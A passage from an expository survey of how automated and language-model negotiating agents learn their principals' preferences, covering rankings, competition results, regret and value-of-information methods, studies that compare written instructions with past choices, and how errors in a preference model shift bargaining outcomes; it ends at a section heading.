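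Long questionnaires also tire people. Baarslag and colleagues call this elicitation fatigue and expect it to be a particular problem in privacy negotiations, where people are reluctant to spend much time on the system. Researchers therefore prefer to ask a few easy questions, and choosing between two deals is easier than scoring either. For this reason, Campigotto and colleagues replaced the numerical judgments required by an earlier version of their program with choices between pairs.

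### What an agent can learn from a ranking

Suppose the candidate's agent does not know the weight on salary, *w*, or the weight on home working, 1 − *w*, but it knows that the middle option on each issue is worth half as much as the best one. The candidate says that $60,000 with three days at home is better than $70,000 with one day. The first deal is worth 1 − *w* and the second is worth *w*, so *w* must be below 0.5. The candidate also prefers $70,000 with two days to $60,000 with three. That means *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) is greater than 1 − *w*, so *w* must be above 0.33. These two easy comparisons narrow *w* to between 0.33 and 0.5, and its true value is 0.4.

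Further comparisons among the nine deals would not narrow the range. A candidate with a salary weight of 0.35 and one with a weight of 0.45 would rank all nine in the same order, but they should still bargain differently. Suppose the employer has offered $65,000 with two days, worth 0.5 to both candidates, and the agent is considering holding out for $60,000 with three days, at the risk of ending up with the present job, worth 0.3. The three-day deal is worth 0.65 to the first candidate and 0.55 to the second. Holding out makes sense for the first if the chance of success is above 57%, but for the second only if it is above 80%.

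The range also depends on what the agent assumed about the middle options. If two days at home give the candidate 90% of the benefit of three, the preference for $70,000 with two days shows only that *w* is above 0.09.

Questions about gambles can supply the missing scale. *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) uses a standard form, in which a person compares a deal with a lottery between the best and worst possible deals. This is an odd question to ask a job candidate, but the answer gives the deal's utility. If the candidate finds $60,000 with three days exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best deal and a 40% chance of the worst, that deal's utility is 0.6, and *w* is 0.4.

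### The 2019 and 2020 competitions

In 2019 the main league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) gave each agent a ranking of a limited number of deals instead of a utility function. The organisers generated the ranking from a hidden utility function, which they also used to score the deal the agent reached. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for 21 agents, each of which met every other agent five times in each scenario. AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.757, ahead of KakeSoba with 0.743 and SAGA with 0.732. The last-placed agent averaged 0.320. winkyAgent ranked first on the product of the two sides' utilities, but only seventh on its own utility.

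The leading agents estimated the hidden function in different ways. AgentGG used a statistical frequency model. WinkyAgent used gradient descent, which adjusts an estimate in small steps to reduce its error. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which makes new guesses from the best earlier ones, and judged each guess by how well its ranking of the deals matched the principal's.

Aydoğan and colleagues concluded that an agent can reconstruct enough of a utility function from a partial ranking. The agents' scores support this only loosely, because they also reflect how well each agent bargained, and the published results include no run in which the same agents knew the full utility function for comparison.

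Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, measured the estimates themselves. Their agent, ANESIA, starts with 20 guesses at the weights and values. Like SAGA, it scores each guess by how well its ranking matches the principal's. Poor guesses then move towards better ones, with some random variation, for 200 generations. (This is the firefly algorithm, named after insects that fly towards brighter flashes.)

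The search was tested on eight scenarios, with two preference profiles in each. When the ranking covered 5% of the possible deals, the estimate put between 63% and 85% of deals in the right order, and when it covered 10%, between 70% and 90%. The longer ranking improved the order in all 16 cases, but in 13 of them the estimated ratings ended up further from the true ones, since the search scores guesses only on their order. In the largest scenario, which has 15,625 possible deals, even the 5% ranking contains 781 deals, more than any candidate or customer is going to put in order.

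Bagga and colleagues report that ANESIA outperformed earlier competition agents. This was true in the negotiations that ended in a deal, where its average utility was 0.95, but only 51% of its negotiations against unfamiliar agents ended in one. Across all of its negotiations against those agents, ANESIA averaged 0.66, while FSEGA2019, which also worked from partial preferences, averaged 0.74.

In 2020, the organisers made the rankings sparser and let agents ask for more information, to find out how much an agent needs. Under the rules published by ANAC (2020), the ranking always included the best and worst possible deals. At any point in a negotiation of up to 200 rounds, an agent could ask its simulated principal to compare another deal with those already ranked. Each question carried a penalty, 0.1 by default, and the organisers subtracted the sum of these penalties, called the "total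 bother", from the utility of the final deal. At the default penalty, an agent that asked three questions and reached a deal worth 0.8 would have scored 0.5.

Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, list the five finalists.

| Agent | Average utility | Average cost of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
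| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| agentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT, which Ninagawa and colleagues built, got the best deals but finished fourth because it had the highest question costs. Hamming agent asked nothing and came second. AgentKT's questions cost it 0.030, but its deals were only 0.016 better than Hamming agent's, and some of that difference may have come from how the two agents bargained. The cost of each question can't have been the main obstacle. AgentKT planned at least five questions for every negotiation, so if it asked them all, each cost about 0.006 or less on average. Ninagawa and colleagues suspect that the initial rankings already contained enough information, though they don't expect this to hold in general.

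AgentKT also learned a lot from each question. For each issue, it took the principal's best deal, changed that issue to its worst option, and asked where the result belonged in the ranking. The lower the changed deal ranked, the more important the issue. For the job candidate, the best deal is $70,000 with three days at home. Cutting the salary to $60,000 leaves a deal worth 0.6, and cutting the days at home to one leaves a deal worth 0.4, so working from home matters more.

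AgentKT then set the weights from this order alone. With *K* issues, the least important got a weight of 1/(2*K*), the most important got 3/(2*K*), and the others were spaced evenly between them. Five issues would get 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 for any principal. The candidate's two issues would get 0.25 for salary and 0.75 for home working, although the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

With the weights fixed, the agent looked for the option values that best fit the ranking. This can turn an error in the weights into an error in the values. Suppose the ranking also shows that the candidate prefers $70,000 with two days to $60,000 with three. Given its weights, agentKT can fit this preference only by giving the second day at home a value of at least 0.67, instead of 0.5. It will then value $60,000 with two days at 0.5 or more, but the candidate would get only 0.3 from that deal, no more than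 from the present job. In preliminary tests after the competition, Ninagawa and colleagues found that a method that also chose the weights was more accurate.

AgentKT used its last three questions to check deals it was about to propose. Its makers chose three arbitrarily because they ran out of time to test other numbers. While AgentKT waited for answers, it kept proposing the principal's favourite deal and accepted no offers.

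The main league dropped the task after 2020.

### Choosing for the worst case

AgentKT used a single estimate of the person's utility function, even though many functions could fit the same answers. An agent can instead consider all the functions that fit and choose a deal that would not be too bad under any of them.

Suppose the employer would sign any of three deals, and the agent knows nothing yet about how much weight the person gives to salary. The regret of choosing a deal is how much less utility it gives the person than the best available deal would. The agent works out each deal's regret under the weight least favourable to that deal.

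| Deal | Utility for the candidate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000, three days | 1 − *w* | 1 (if only salary matters) |
| $65,000, two days | 0.5 | 0.5 (if only one issue matters) |
| $70,000, one day | *w* | 1 (if only home working matters) |

An agent that follows the minimax regret rule would choose the middle deal, which has the smallest worst-case regret. If the agent can ask a question first, it looks for the one that leaves the smallest regret after the least helpful answer. It might ask whether the candidate prefers $70,000 with two days to $60,000 with three. If the candidate does, *w* could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1, and the safest choice, $70,000 with one day, could still leave a regret of 0.33. A better question is whether the candidate prefers $60,000 with three days to $70,000 with one. Either answer reduces the regret to zero. If the candidate prefers three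 days, *w* is below 0.5 and no other deal on the table can be better, so the agent can stop without learning that *w* is 0.4.

*Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) applies the rule to a data centre. A central program divides computing capacity among several workload managers, programs that each serve a group of customers. A manager can calculate the revenue from a given share, but the calculation is slow, so the central program requests only a few figures. It assumes that extra capacity never lowers revenue. With 20 units to divide between two managers, knowing each one's revenue at 10, 15 and 20 units was enough to show that the best division gave one of them between 10 and 15.

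The central program calculates each proposed division's maximum regret, which is the most additional revenue a rival division could earn under any revenue curves that fit the answers so far. It picks the division with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is still too large, it asks each manager another question. Finding the best question exactly would take too long, so the program compares two stretches of the manager's revenue curve. One contains the manager's proposed share, and the other contains the manager's share in the rival division that produces the maximum regret. The program asks for the revenue at the midpoint of the more uncertain stretch.

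In simulations with three and four managers, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, much faster than when the program asked questions at random or halved every interval. Boutilier and colleagues could not prove that regret always falls this fast. If a manager earns nothing below some threshold and the full amount above it, as it might under a contract that pays only for fast service, the program may never know for sure where the threshold is. In the worst case, no finite number of questions brings the regret below half of the most that any one manager could earn.

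Minimax regret needs no information about what people usually want. That suits a data centre whose workload keeps changing, but it wastes such information when the agent has it. If 19 of the last 20 candidates cared more about home working than salary, the agent could sensibly propose $60,000 with three days at home without asking anything, but the minimax rule would still pick the middle deal.

### What an answer is worth

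An agent that can put probabilities on its principal's preferences can calculate whether a question is worth asking. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) takes this calculation from a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In that problem, someone faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, can pay to open them one at a time, and may keep only one prize. In the negotiation, the boxes are possible deals, and opening one means asking the principal how much they value that deal.

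Each unopened box has an index, *z*, which solves

E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] = *c*

where *x* is the unknown value of the prize and *c* is the cost of looking. The left side is the average gain from looking for someone who already has a prize worth *z*. At the index, this gain exactly covers the cost.

Suppose a deal could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal, with all values equally likely, and a question costs 0.02. If the agent already has a deal worth *z*, asking about the uncertain one brings an average gain of (1 − *z*)²/2. This equals the cost when *z* is 0.8, which is the uncertain deal's index. If the existing deal is worth 0.7, the average gain is 0.045, so asking is worth the cost. If it is worth 0.9, the gain is only 0.005. Asking can help even though the uncertain deal is worth just 0.5 on average, because the agent can keep its existing deal if the answer is disappointing.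 At the 2020 competition's default cost of 0.1, the index would fall to 0.55.

When several deals are uncertain, the agent keeps asking about the one with the highest index until the best deal it knows of is worth more than every remaining index. Weitzman proved that no other procedure does better on average. Baarslag and Gerding adjusted the values for the chance that the counterparty refuses, and illustrated the rule with an agent buying software for a user named Alice. Each question reduces the value of the outcome by 0.2, and going without the software is worth 0.2.

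| Deal | Possible worth to Alice | Chance that the supplier agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky proposal | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Safe proposal | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Ambitious offer | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

Under the rule, the agent asks about the risky proposal and accepts it if it is worth more than 0.325. Otherwise, the agent asks about the ambitious offer and then makes that offer.

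This plan is optimal only because Baarslag and Gerding do not let the agent propose or accept a deal it has not asked about. They made this rule to guarantee that Alice never ends up with a deal worse than no deal. Here the rule lowers her average result. The plan gives her about 0.35 on average after the cost of questions, whereas accepting the safe proposal without asking would give her 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4.

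Lifting the ban also changes the earlier example. An agent that may accept the uncertain deal without knowing its value gets 0.5 from it on average, so a question helps only if the answer could change the agent's choice. If the alternative is worth 0.1, the uncertain deal is nearly always better, and asking adds only 0.005 on average. A question that costs 0.02 is therefore worth asking only if the alternative is worth between 0.2 and 0.8.

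In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) let the agent ask questions that narrow the range of what a deal might be worth to the person without giving an exact value. They valued each question by its effect on a whole series of planned offers. If the counterparty's acceptance of one offer is independent of the others, the best plan is to make the chosen offers in descending order of expected utility. The value of a question is the expected result of the best plan after the person answers, minus the expected result of the best plan now.

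In their example, an agent sells a household's energy to a neighbour. It can offer battery capacity immediately, which is worth, say, 0.7 to the household, or energy in 15 minutes, which is worth between 0.5 and 1. If the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting either offer, the agent plans to offer the later delivery first, because it is worth 0.75 on average. The agent could ask the householder whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75. If the householder says yes, the plan stays the same. If the householder says no, the average drops to 0.625, and the agent should offer the battery capacity first, which raises the expected result from 0.612 to 0.66. The chance of a no is 50%, so the question is worth half of that 0.048 gain, or 0.024. If the battery capacity were worth only 0.6, the agent would offer the later delivery first whatever the householder said, so the question would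 be worth nothing.

In tests on three small scenarios from the 2012 competition, an agent that chose its questions this way did better at every penalty level than agents that tried to reduce their uncertainty about the principal as fast as possible. Those agents asked about deals that the counterparty was unlikely to accept. The method clearly did better than asking nothing as long as the penalty for each question was less than 6% of the largest possible utility. It looks only one question ahead, because planning a whole series of questions takes too much computing.

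Later work refined both approaches. Mohammad and Nakadai objected that the index rule requires finding a deal's exact value, which may take many questions when one would be enough to rule the deal out. Their method asks a yes-or-no question about whether a deal is worth more than a cut-off, and picks both the deal and the most useful cut-off. In *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation* (2024), Magra, Baarslag and Spreij returned to reducing uncertainty about the principal and worked out the best questions for one type of additive utility function.

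All these methods need a cost for each question, in units of utility, but nobody has established what a question costs a principal. The experiments tried a range of values. A fixed value can't be right for every negotiation. A cost of 0.02 is a dollar when $50 is at stake, which is reasonable for a minute of someone's attention, but it is $10,000 when $500,000 is at stake. An agent negotiating a large contract should probably ask far more questions than the agents in these experiments did.

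### When people answer wrongly

The simulated principals in this research were also unusually reliable. ANAC's organisers derived every ranking from a fixed utility function. Baarslag and Gerding treated each answer as certain, and Baarslag and Kaisers simulated a user who always told the truth. The workload managers in the data centre calculated their answers. Real people misread questions, change their minds and respond to the way a choice is presented. Baarslag and colleagues note that negotiators often judge an offer by what they think the other side is getting, even though that doesn't change what they receive themselves. A candidate might therefore rank the same deals differently after hearing how much money the employer would save.

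A single wrong answer can permanently mislead an agent that uses minimax regret. If the candidate carelessly picks $70,000 with one day over $60,000 with three, the agent discards every weight below 0.5, including the true one. It then chooses the $70,000 deal and calculates that the largest possible regret is zero, although the candidate's actual regret is 0.2. If a later answer contradicts the first, no utility function fits both and the method fails. Campigotto and colleagues make this objection to minimax-regret methods generally.

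The program CLEO repeatedly shows a person two options, such as two houses, and asks which is better. It then looks for the utility function that best fits the answers, even if it disagrees with some of them. A wrong answer therefore skews the estimate but doesn't rule anything out. In tests with inaccurate answers, CLEO still moved towards the best options and recovered from poor early choices.

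A Bayesian agent can recover from a wrong answer if it assumes that people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether a candidate cares more about salary or home working, and assumes that 90% of answers are right. If the candidate prefers home working but carelessly answers "salary", the probability of salary rises to 90%. One correct answer brings it back to 50%, and another raises the probability of home working to 90%. The agent recovers as long as it doesn't stop after the first answer and can ask two more questions.

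This arithmetic assumes the mistakes are independent, which is reasonable for slips of attention but not for errors caused by the question itself. If the wording makes salary seem more important, the same wording will probably produce the same answer next time, and the agent will become more confident in its mistake. The agent could reword the question, but if the candidate then answers differently, it still has to decide which answer to act on.

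## Preference models made from words or from past choices

Rankings, lotteries and yes-or-no questions produce a table of weights and values. An agent built on a language model usually gets text instead, either instructions the principal wrote or the results of an interview, as in Anthropic's office market.

Text can convey many preferences and circumstances that a table cannot. If a buyer tells the agent that the old fridge died this morning, the agent can infer that a seller who offers a loan fridge is making a real concession. The buyer can add that scratches are fine if they are on the back, or that the seller is a neighbour and the agent should stay friendly. An additive utility function cannot represent the wish to stay friendly with the neighbour, and it could account for the scratches only if somebody had thought to include them as an issue to negotiate.

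People usually don't say how much of one thing they would give up for another. Suppose a buyer's whole instruction is "get me a good price, but I need it soon", and the agent finds three offers. The buyer might be willing to pay $5 to avoid a day's wait, or $40. The table adds the cost of waiting to each price.

| Offer | Total cost to the patient buyer ($5 a day) | Total cost to the hurried buyer ($40 a day) |
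|---|---|---|
| $600, delivery in 1 day | $605 | $640 |
| $520, delivery in 5 days | $545 | $720 |
| $450, delivery in 12 days | $510 | $930 |

Both buyers want a low price and an early delivery, but they rank the offers in opposite orders. An agent that mistakes the patient buyer for the hurried one buys the $600 fridge, which leaves the patient buyer $95 worse off than the best offer would. The opposite mistake costs the hurried buyer $290. Stronger wording, such as "I really need it soon", would not be enough for the agent to pick the right offer, but "I'd pay about $40 to get it a day earlier" would.

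*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

### How language models fill the gaps

The agent still has to pick an offer, so the language model fills in the missing trade-off. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Often the ranking isn't enough to determine the answer. Someone who ranks a car first, then a laptop, a phone and a bicycle could prefer either the car and the bicycle or the laptop and the phone. The models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when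 it was the only item in that bundle and the other bundle had 20. Their answers seldom identified this as an assumption.

Newer models differ in how often they disclose such guesses. According to *AgentHabit* (2026), most GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often fill in missing information without asking or saying so. Stating an assumption helps only if the principal reads it before the agent commits to a deal.

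Negotiators constantly face a trade-off that instructions rarely mention, between a certain deal and a chance of a better one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much risk twelve models take when nobody tells them how much to take. Each model chose repeatedly between investments with different average returns (μ) and standard deviations (σ), which measure how widely the returns vary. The researchers summed up each model's choices with the formula

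V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models disliked risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose the choice is between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. At the lowest β the riskier investment scores higher (6.9 against 5.6), and at the highest β the safer one does (4.4 against −1.4). Two people could give the same instruction to different models and get different investments. The models at the two extremes were small ones, though, and every model had to answer with a single letter, so a model that reasons before it chooses may behave differently. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, which is useful to a principal who knows their own.

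The wording of instructions matters even when everybody wants the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere, and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. The researchers paid participants according to the surplus their agents won. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%.

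### Testing instructions against choices

An agent can also learn from what a person has chosen before. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and preferences put into words "stated". Ellis and Huang compared the two in an online experiment with 267 American adults.

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. While writing, they could review their choices and statistics such as each lottery's average payment. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similarly constructed pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to grade the agents. A bonus depended on one lottery drawn at random from the participant's own final choices or from an agent's, so careless instructions could cost participants money.

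For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One received only the 13 earlier choices, and the other received only the written instructions. An agent's match rate was the share of the 13 new pairs on which it picked the same lottery as the participant.

| Type of question | Agent given past choices | Agent given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (mostly a clear difference in value) | 99% | 95% |
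| Hard (close in value, or no obvious rule) | 69% | 66% |
| Designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |

The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a question per participant. An agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65% of the choices, so the instructions added six percentage points and the past choices added nine. An agent given only two past choices did as well as one given the instructions, as long as those choices didn't come from the easy questions.

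Much of the problem was that most people left the necessary information out of their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, using each participant's 13 choices, an agent given only this text matched 73%, so text can evidently convey that information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, although the instructions it wrote did no better than the participants' own.

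The agent given choices had its largest advantage over the agent given instructions among people whose attitude to risk is hard to describe. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by four should not change the preference. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals for each participant. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent given instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given choices.

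Past choices conveyed preferences better than written instructions for 46% of participants, and instructions did better for 28%. The two tied for the remaining 27%. With only 13 questions, one lucky match can move a person from one group to another.

Participants were poor judges of which agent represented them better. Before the final 13 pairs, each picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most participants (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent with their instructions thought it was more accurate, when on average it was less so. Those who picked the agent with their choices were right on average, though they greatly overestimated its lead.

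People can also be wrong about what drives their choices, perhaps including how much urgency matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to choose, from pairs of situations, the one in which they would rather have an AI draft an email. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but in their 750 choices urgency on its own had no detectable effect, and the effort of writing the email mattered most. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because participants had ranked effort almost as high as urgency. Weighting the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly worse than equal weights (58.9%), while weights estimated from their choices predicted 61.3%. Similarly, a buyer who tells an agent they need a fridge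 soon may refuse to pay for faster delivery.

Both studies treat people's choices as their true preferences and judge their words by how well they match those choices. Someone might write "always take the higher average payment", mean it, and then drift from it by the tenth lottery. The match rate would count their instruction as an error. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that the true preference may be unclear when words and choices diverge, for instance because people give in to immediate rewards. An agent that has both kinds of information must decide which to follow. When the words and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the words 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so whether a principal's instructions outweigh their habits depends partly on the model.

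### Objections to learning from choices

An agent that learns from people's choices may also learn their careless mistakes, but it can check the choices against each other. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues turn each choice of one deal over another into an inequality that an additive utility function should satisfy. Each inequality has a slack variable that measures how far the function violates it, and the method selects the function with the least total slack. It also needs the person's favourite deal, because otherwise a function that rated every deal at zero would fit perfectly. If any slack remains, no additive function fits all the choices, and the agent can ask the person about the ones that conflict.

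Tsimpoukis and colleagues conclude that in such a case at least one of the person's judgments is wrong, but the additive function may be wrong instead. A job candidate might sensibly choose a rail pass over a gym membership when the job requires four days in the office, and the gym membership when it requires one. No additive function can represent both preferences. The check also misses any mistake that a person makes consistently.

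Past choices were also made in different circumstances. Someone who bought the cheapest fridge as a student may have had no money for a better one. Saracay and colleagues found that five language models recommended products well when given a shopper's full preferences, but none could recover those preferences through conversation, and adding the shopper's past ratings helped very little. The lottery experiment largely avoided this mismatch between past and present circumstances because the new choices closely resembled the old ones. A negotiating agent can do something similar by asking the principal to make a few new choices between deals like the ones on offer. It would probably need more than two such choices for a deal with many issues.

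A third worry is privacy, because a purchase history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy to an agent that needs only the price its principal would pay for a fridge. Many services already ask for sensitive data they don't need for their core function, according to *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022), which proposes an agent that learns a user's privacy preferences and negotiates the permissions. Choices between hypothetical deals reveal less than a purchase history does. Instructions can also reveal information that helps a seller, such as "I need it soon because I'm moving out on Friday."

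### When many attributes matter

Preference models made from either words or choices contain some error, which accumulates as more attributes matter to the person. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, studies this in a mathematical model of AI clones, programs that stand in for people when searching for a partner, an employee or a therapist.

The model represents each person as a point in *k*-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute. The searcher is at the centre, everyone else is at a random point within a distance of 1, and closer people are better matches. A clone has its owner's attributes plus an independent random error on each, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². The searcher can either meet *m* people, judge them without error and choose the closest, or let a platform compare clones and pick the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's.

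With one attribute, the closest of *m* people is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, which approaches zero as *m* grows. The platform's average distance stays above zero however many clones it compares, because two clones can be identical when their owners are not. If σ is 0.05, meeting 17 people is better than searching an unlimited pool of clones. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings beats the platform, whatever the error and the number of attributes. The main result is that two meetings are enough when there are sufficiently many attributes.

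With *k* attributes, a clone's total error is typically about σ√*k*. If σ² is 0.05, the error is about 0.7 with 10 attributes and 2.7 with 150, although nobody in the model is more than 1 away from the searcher. With errors this large, the closest clone is closest mostly by chance. In Liang's simulation with this σ² and 10,000 clones, the platform did better than two meetings when there were few attributes, and worse when there were about 150 or more.

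With 150 attributes, holding two meetings also helps little, since a random stranger is on average 0.993 away and the closer of two strangers is 0.990 away. The result also depends on how the model scales. Everyone stays within a distance of 1, so people differ less on each attribute as attributes are added, while the clone's error on each attribute stays the same. If that error shrank in proportion, and was small to begin with, an unlimited pool of clones would keep its advantage over two meetings.

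Liang notes that clones may still work well if only a few attributes matter or if some can be predicted from others. An agent bargaining over a price and a delivery date meets the first condition. A family describing its ideal home to an AI system, one of Liang's examples, may meet neither. In Liang's model, a larger pool of options brings only a limited improvement, while the expected mismatch falls to zero as the clone's error does. This suggests that the family would gain more from a better description than from a longer list of houses.

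In this model, keeping data private makes a person less likely to be selected. If the platform has more data on some people, it makes better clones of them and is more likely to select them, even though they are no better as matches. As the number of attributes grows, the probability that the chosen match comes from the group with more data approaches 1.

### Measuring a preference model's accuracy

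Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of deals that the model ranks in the same order as the person. The match rate, used in the lottery experiment, is the share of actual decisions on which the model and the person agree. Utility lost, or regret, is the difference in the person's true utility between the best available deal and the one the agent chose.

Pairwise accuracy depends on which pairs the researcher tests. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judgment. Their accuracy on a standard set of answers can be misleading if the model being trained produces very different answers. A preference model could likewise do well on random pairs of deals but badly on pairs drawn from the few deals a counterparty would sign.

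Rankings also contain no information about the principal's limit, so *Mind or Message?* (2026), a study of how well language models read a negotiating partner, reports errors in estimating the reservation value separately from accuracy in estimating priorities. Tsimpoukis and colleagues add another measure, the largest gap between estimated and true utility on any single deal, which can expose a serious mistake that an average would hide.

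A buyer can lose very different amounts of surplus under two models with the same pairwise accuracy. Suppose the buyer is choosing among four fridges. The table shows the surplus from each.

| Fridge | True surplus | Rank in model 1 | Rank in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 2 | 2 |
| B | $85 | 1 | 3 |
| C | $30 | 4 | 1 |
| D | $25 | 3 | 4 |

Each model ranks four of the six pairs correctly. Model 1 reverses A and B, and also C and D. Model 2 wrongly ranks C above both A and B. An agent using model 1 buys fridge B and loses $5 compared with the best choice, while an agent using model 2 buys fridge C and loses $60. Similarly, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it.

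Utility lost is the measure closest to what a principal cares about, but calculating it requires the true utility function. Researchers know that function only when they invent the principal, as the competition organisers did, or dictate the goal, as Imas and colleagues did by paying for surplus. With real preferences they usually have to use a match rate, which counts every mismatch equally. In the lottery experiment, the agent with instructions missed 5% of the easy questions and the agent with past choices missed 1%. Those few misses may have been among the ones that lost the most utility, because the easy questions included the pairs with large differences in value.

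## How an error in the preference model changes the deal

When a buyer's agent picks the wrong fridge, a more accurate model of the buyer's preferences could only have helped. The effect of a more accurate model is harder to predict in a negotiation, because the model also influences the price. For example, an agent that overestimates the lowest price a seller will accept loses some sales but gets more for the rest.

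### A wrong limit

Suppose a seller will take no less than $400 for a used piano. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $300 to $600. Each side has an agent that reports a limit to a marketplace. If the buyer's reported limit is at least as high as the seller's, the piano sells at the midpoint of the two. The buyer's agent reports the buyer's true limit. The seller's agent reports *R*, the limit in its preference model, which may be wrong.

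For any *R* between 300 and 600, the chance of a sale is (600 − R)/300. The buyers who get the piano have limits between *R* and 600, so their average limit is (R + 600)/2. The average price lies halfway between that figure and *R*, at 0.75R + 150. Subtracting the seller's true limit of 400 leaves an average surplus of 0.75R − 250 on each sale, and multiplying by the chance of a sale gives

expected surplus = (600 − R)(0.75R − 250)/300 = (−150,000 + 700R − 0.75R²)/300

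| Limit in the model | Chance of a sale | Average price | Seller's expected surplus | Buyer's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $333.33 | 89% | $400 | $0 | $59.26 |
| $400 (correct) | 67% | $450 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| $466.67 | 44% | $500 | $44.44 | $14.81 |
| $533.33 | 22% | $550 | $33.33 | $3.70 |

The seller does best when the model sets the seller's limit $66.67 too high. The agent then turns away every buyer with a limit between $400 and $466.67 but gets $33.33 more from each of the others. A limit $133.33 too high earns the seller as much as the correct one. A limit that is too low is much worse. If the model sets it at $333.33, half of the sales are below $400, and the losses on those cancel the gains on the rest.

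The correct limit gives the largest combined surplus, $66.67. When the model's limit is $66.67 too high, the seller gains $11.11 and the buyer loses $18.52.

With this agent, sellers are right to name a higher figure than they mean. If an interviewer persuaded such a seller to give the true figure of $400, the model would be more accurate, but the seller could lose $11.

Random errors do hurt the seller. If the agent is equally likely to record a limit $66.67 too high or $66.67 too low, the seller averages $22.22, a third less than with the correct limit. An error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s* dollars costs the seller about 0.0025*s*² dollars, or $4 when *s* is 40. Questioning the seller carefully is worth the trouble when it removes these random errors.

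Consistent errors also add up across many deals, which someone selling one piano would never notice. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to deal with one by one, which spreads systematic errors as well as gains across transactions. A firm that sold a thousand such pianos with every limit $66.67 too low would give up about $33,000.

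When agents haggle over many rounds, a wrong limit affects the price even if the agent never concedes that far, because clock-based strategies concede towards the limit. If the agent selling the folding bicycle had a limit of $45 instead of $30, and faced the same steadily rising offers, the yielding version would sell for about $56 instead of $51. The stubborn version would sell for about $69, only $1 more than before, because it has conceded little by the time the offers meet.

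The stubborn agent also shows that a seller can get a high price when its agent has the correct limit. In the piano market, too, the overstated limit helps only because the seller's agent bargains naively. A more strategic agent would report a different limit from the one it believes. If it believes its principal's limit is *c*, its best report is 200 + 2c/3, which is $466.67 when *c* is the correct $400, and the seller gets the full $44.44. With this agent, errors in either direction cost the seller money. The agent reports $511.11 if its model is $66.67 too high and $422.22 if it is $66.67 too low, and the seller's surplus falls to $39.51 in both cases.

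### Sending a tougher agent

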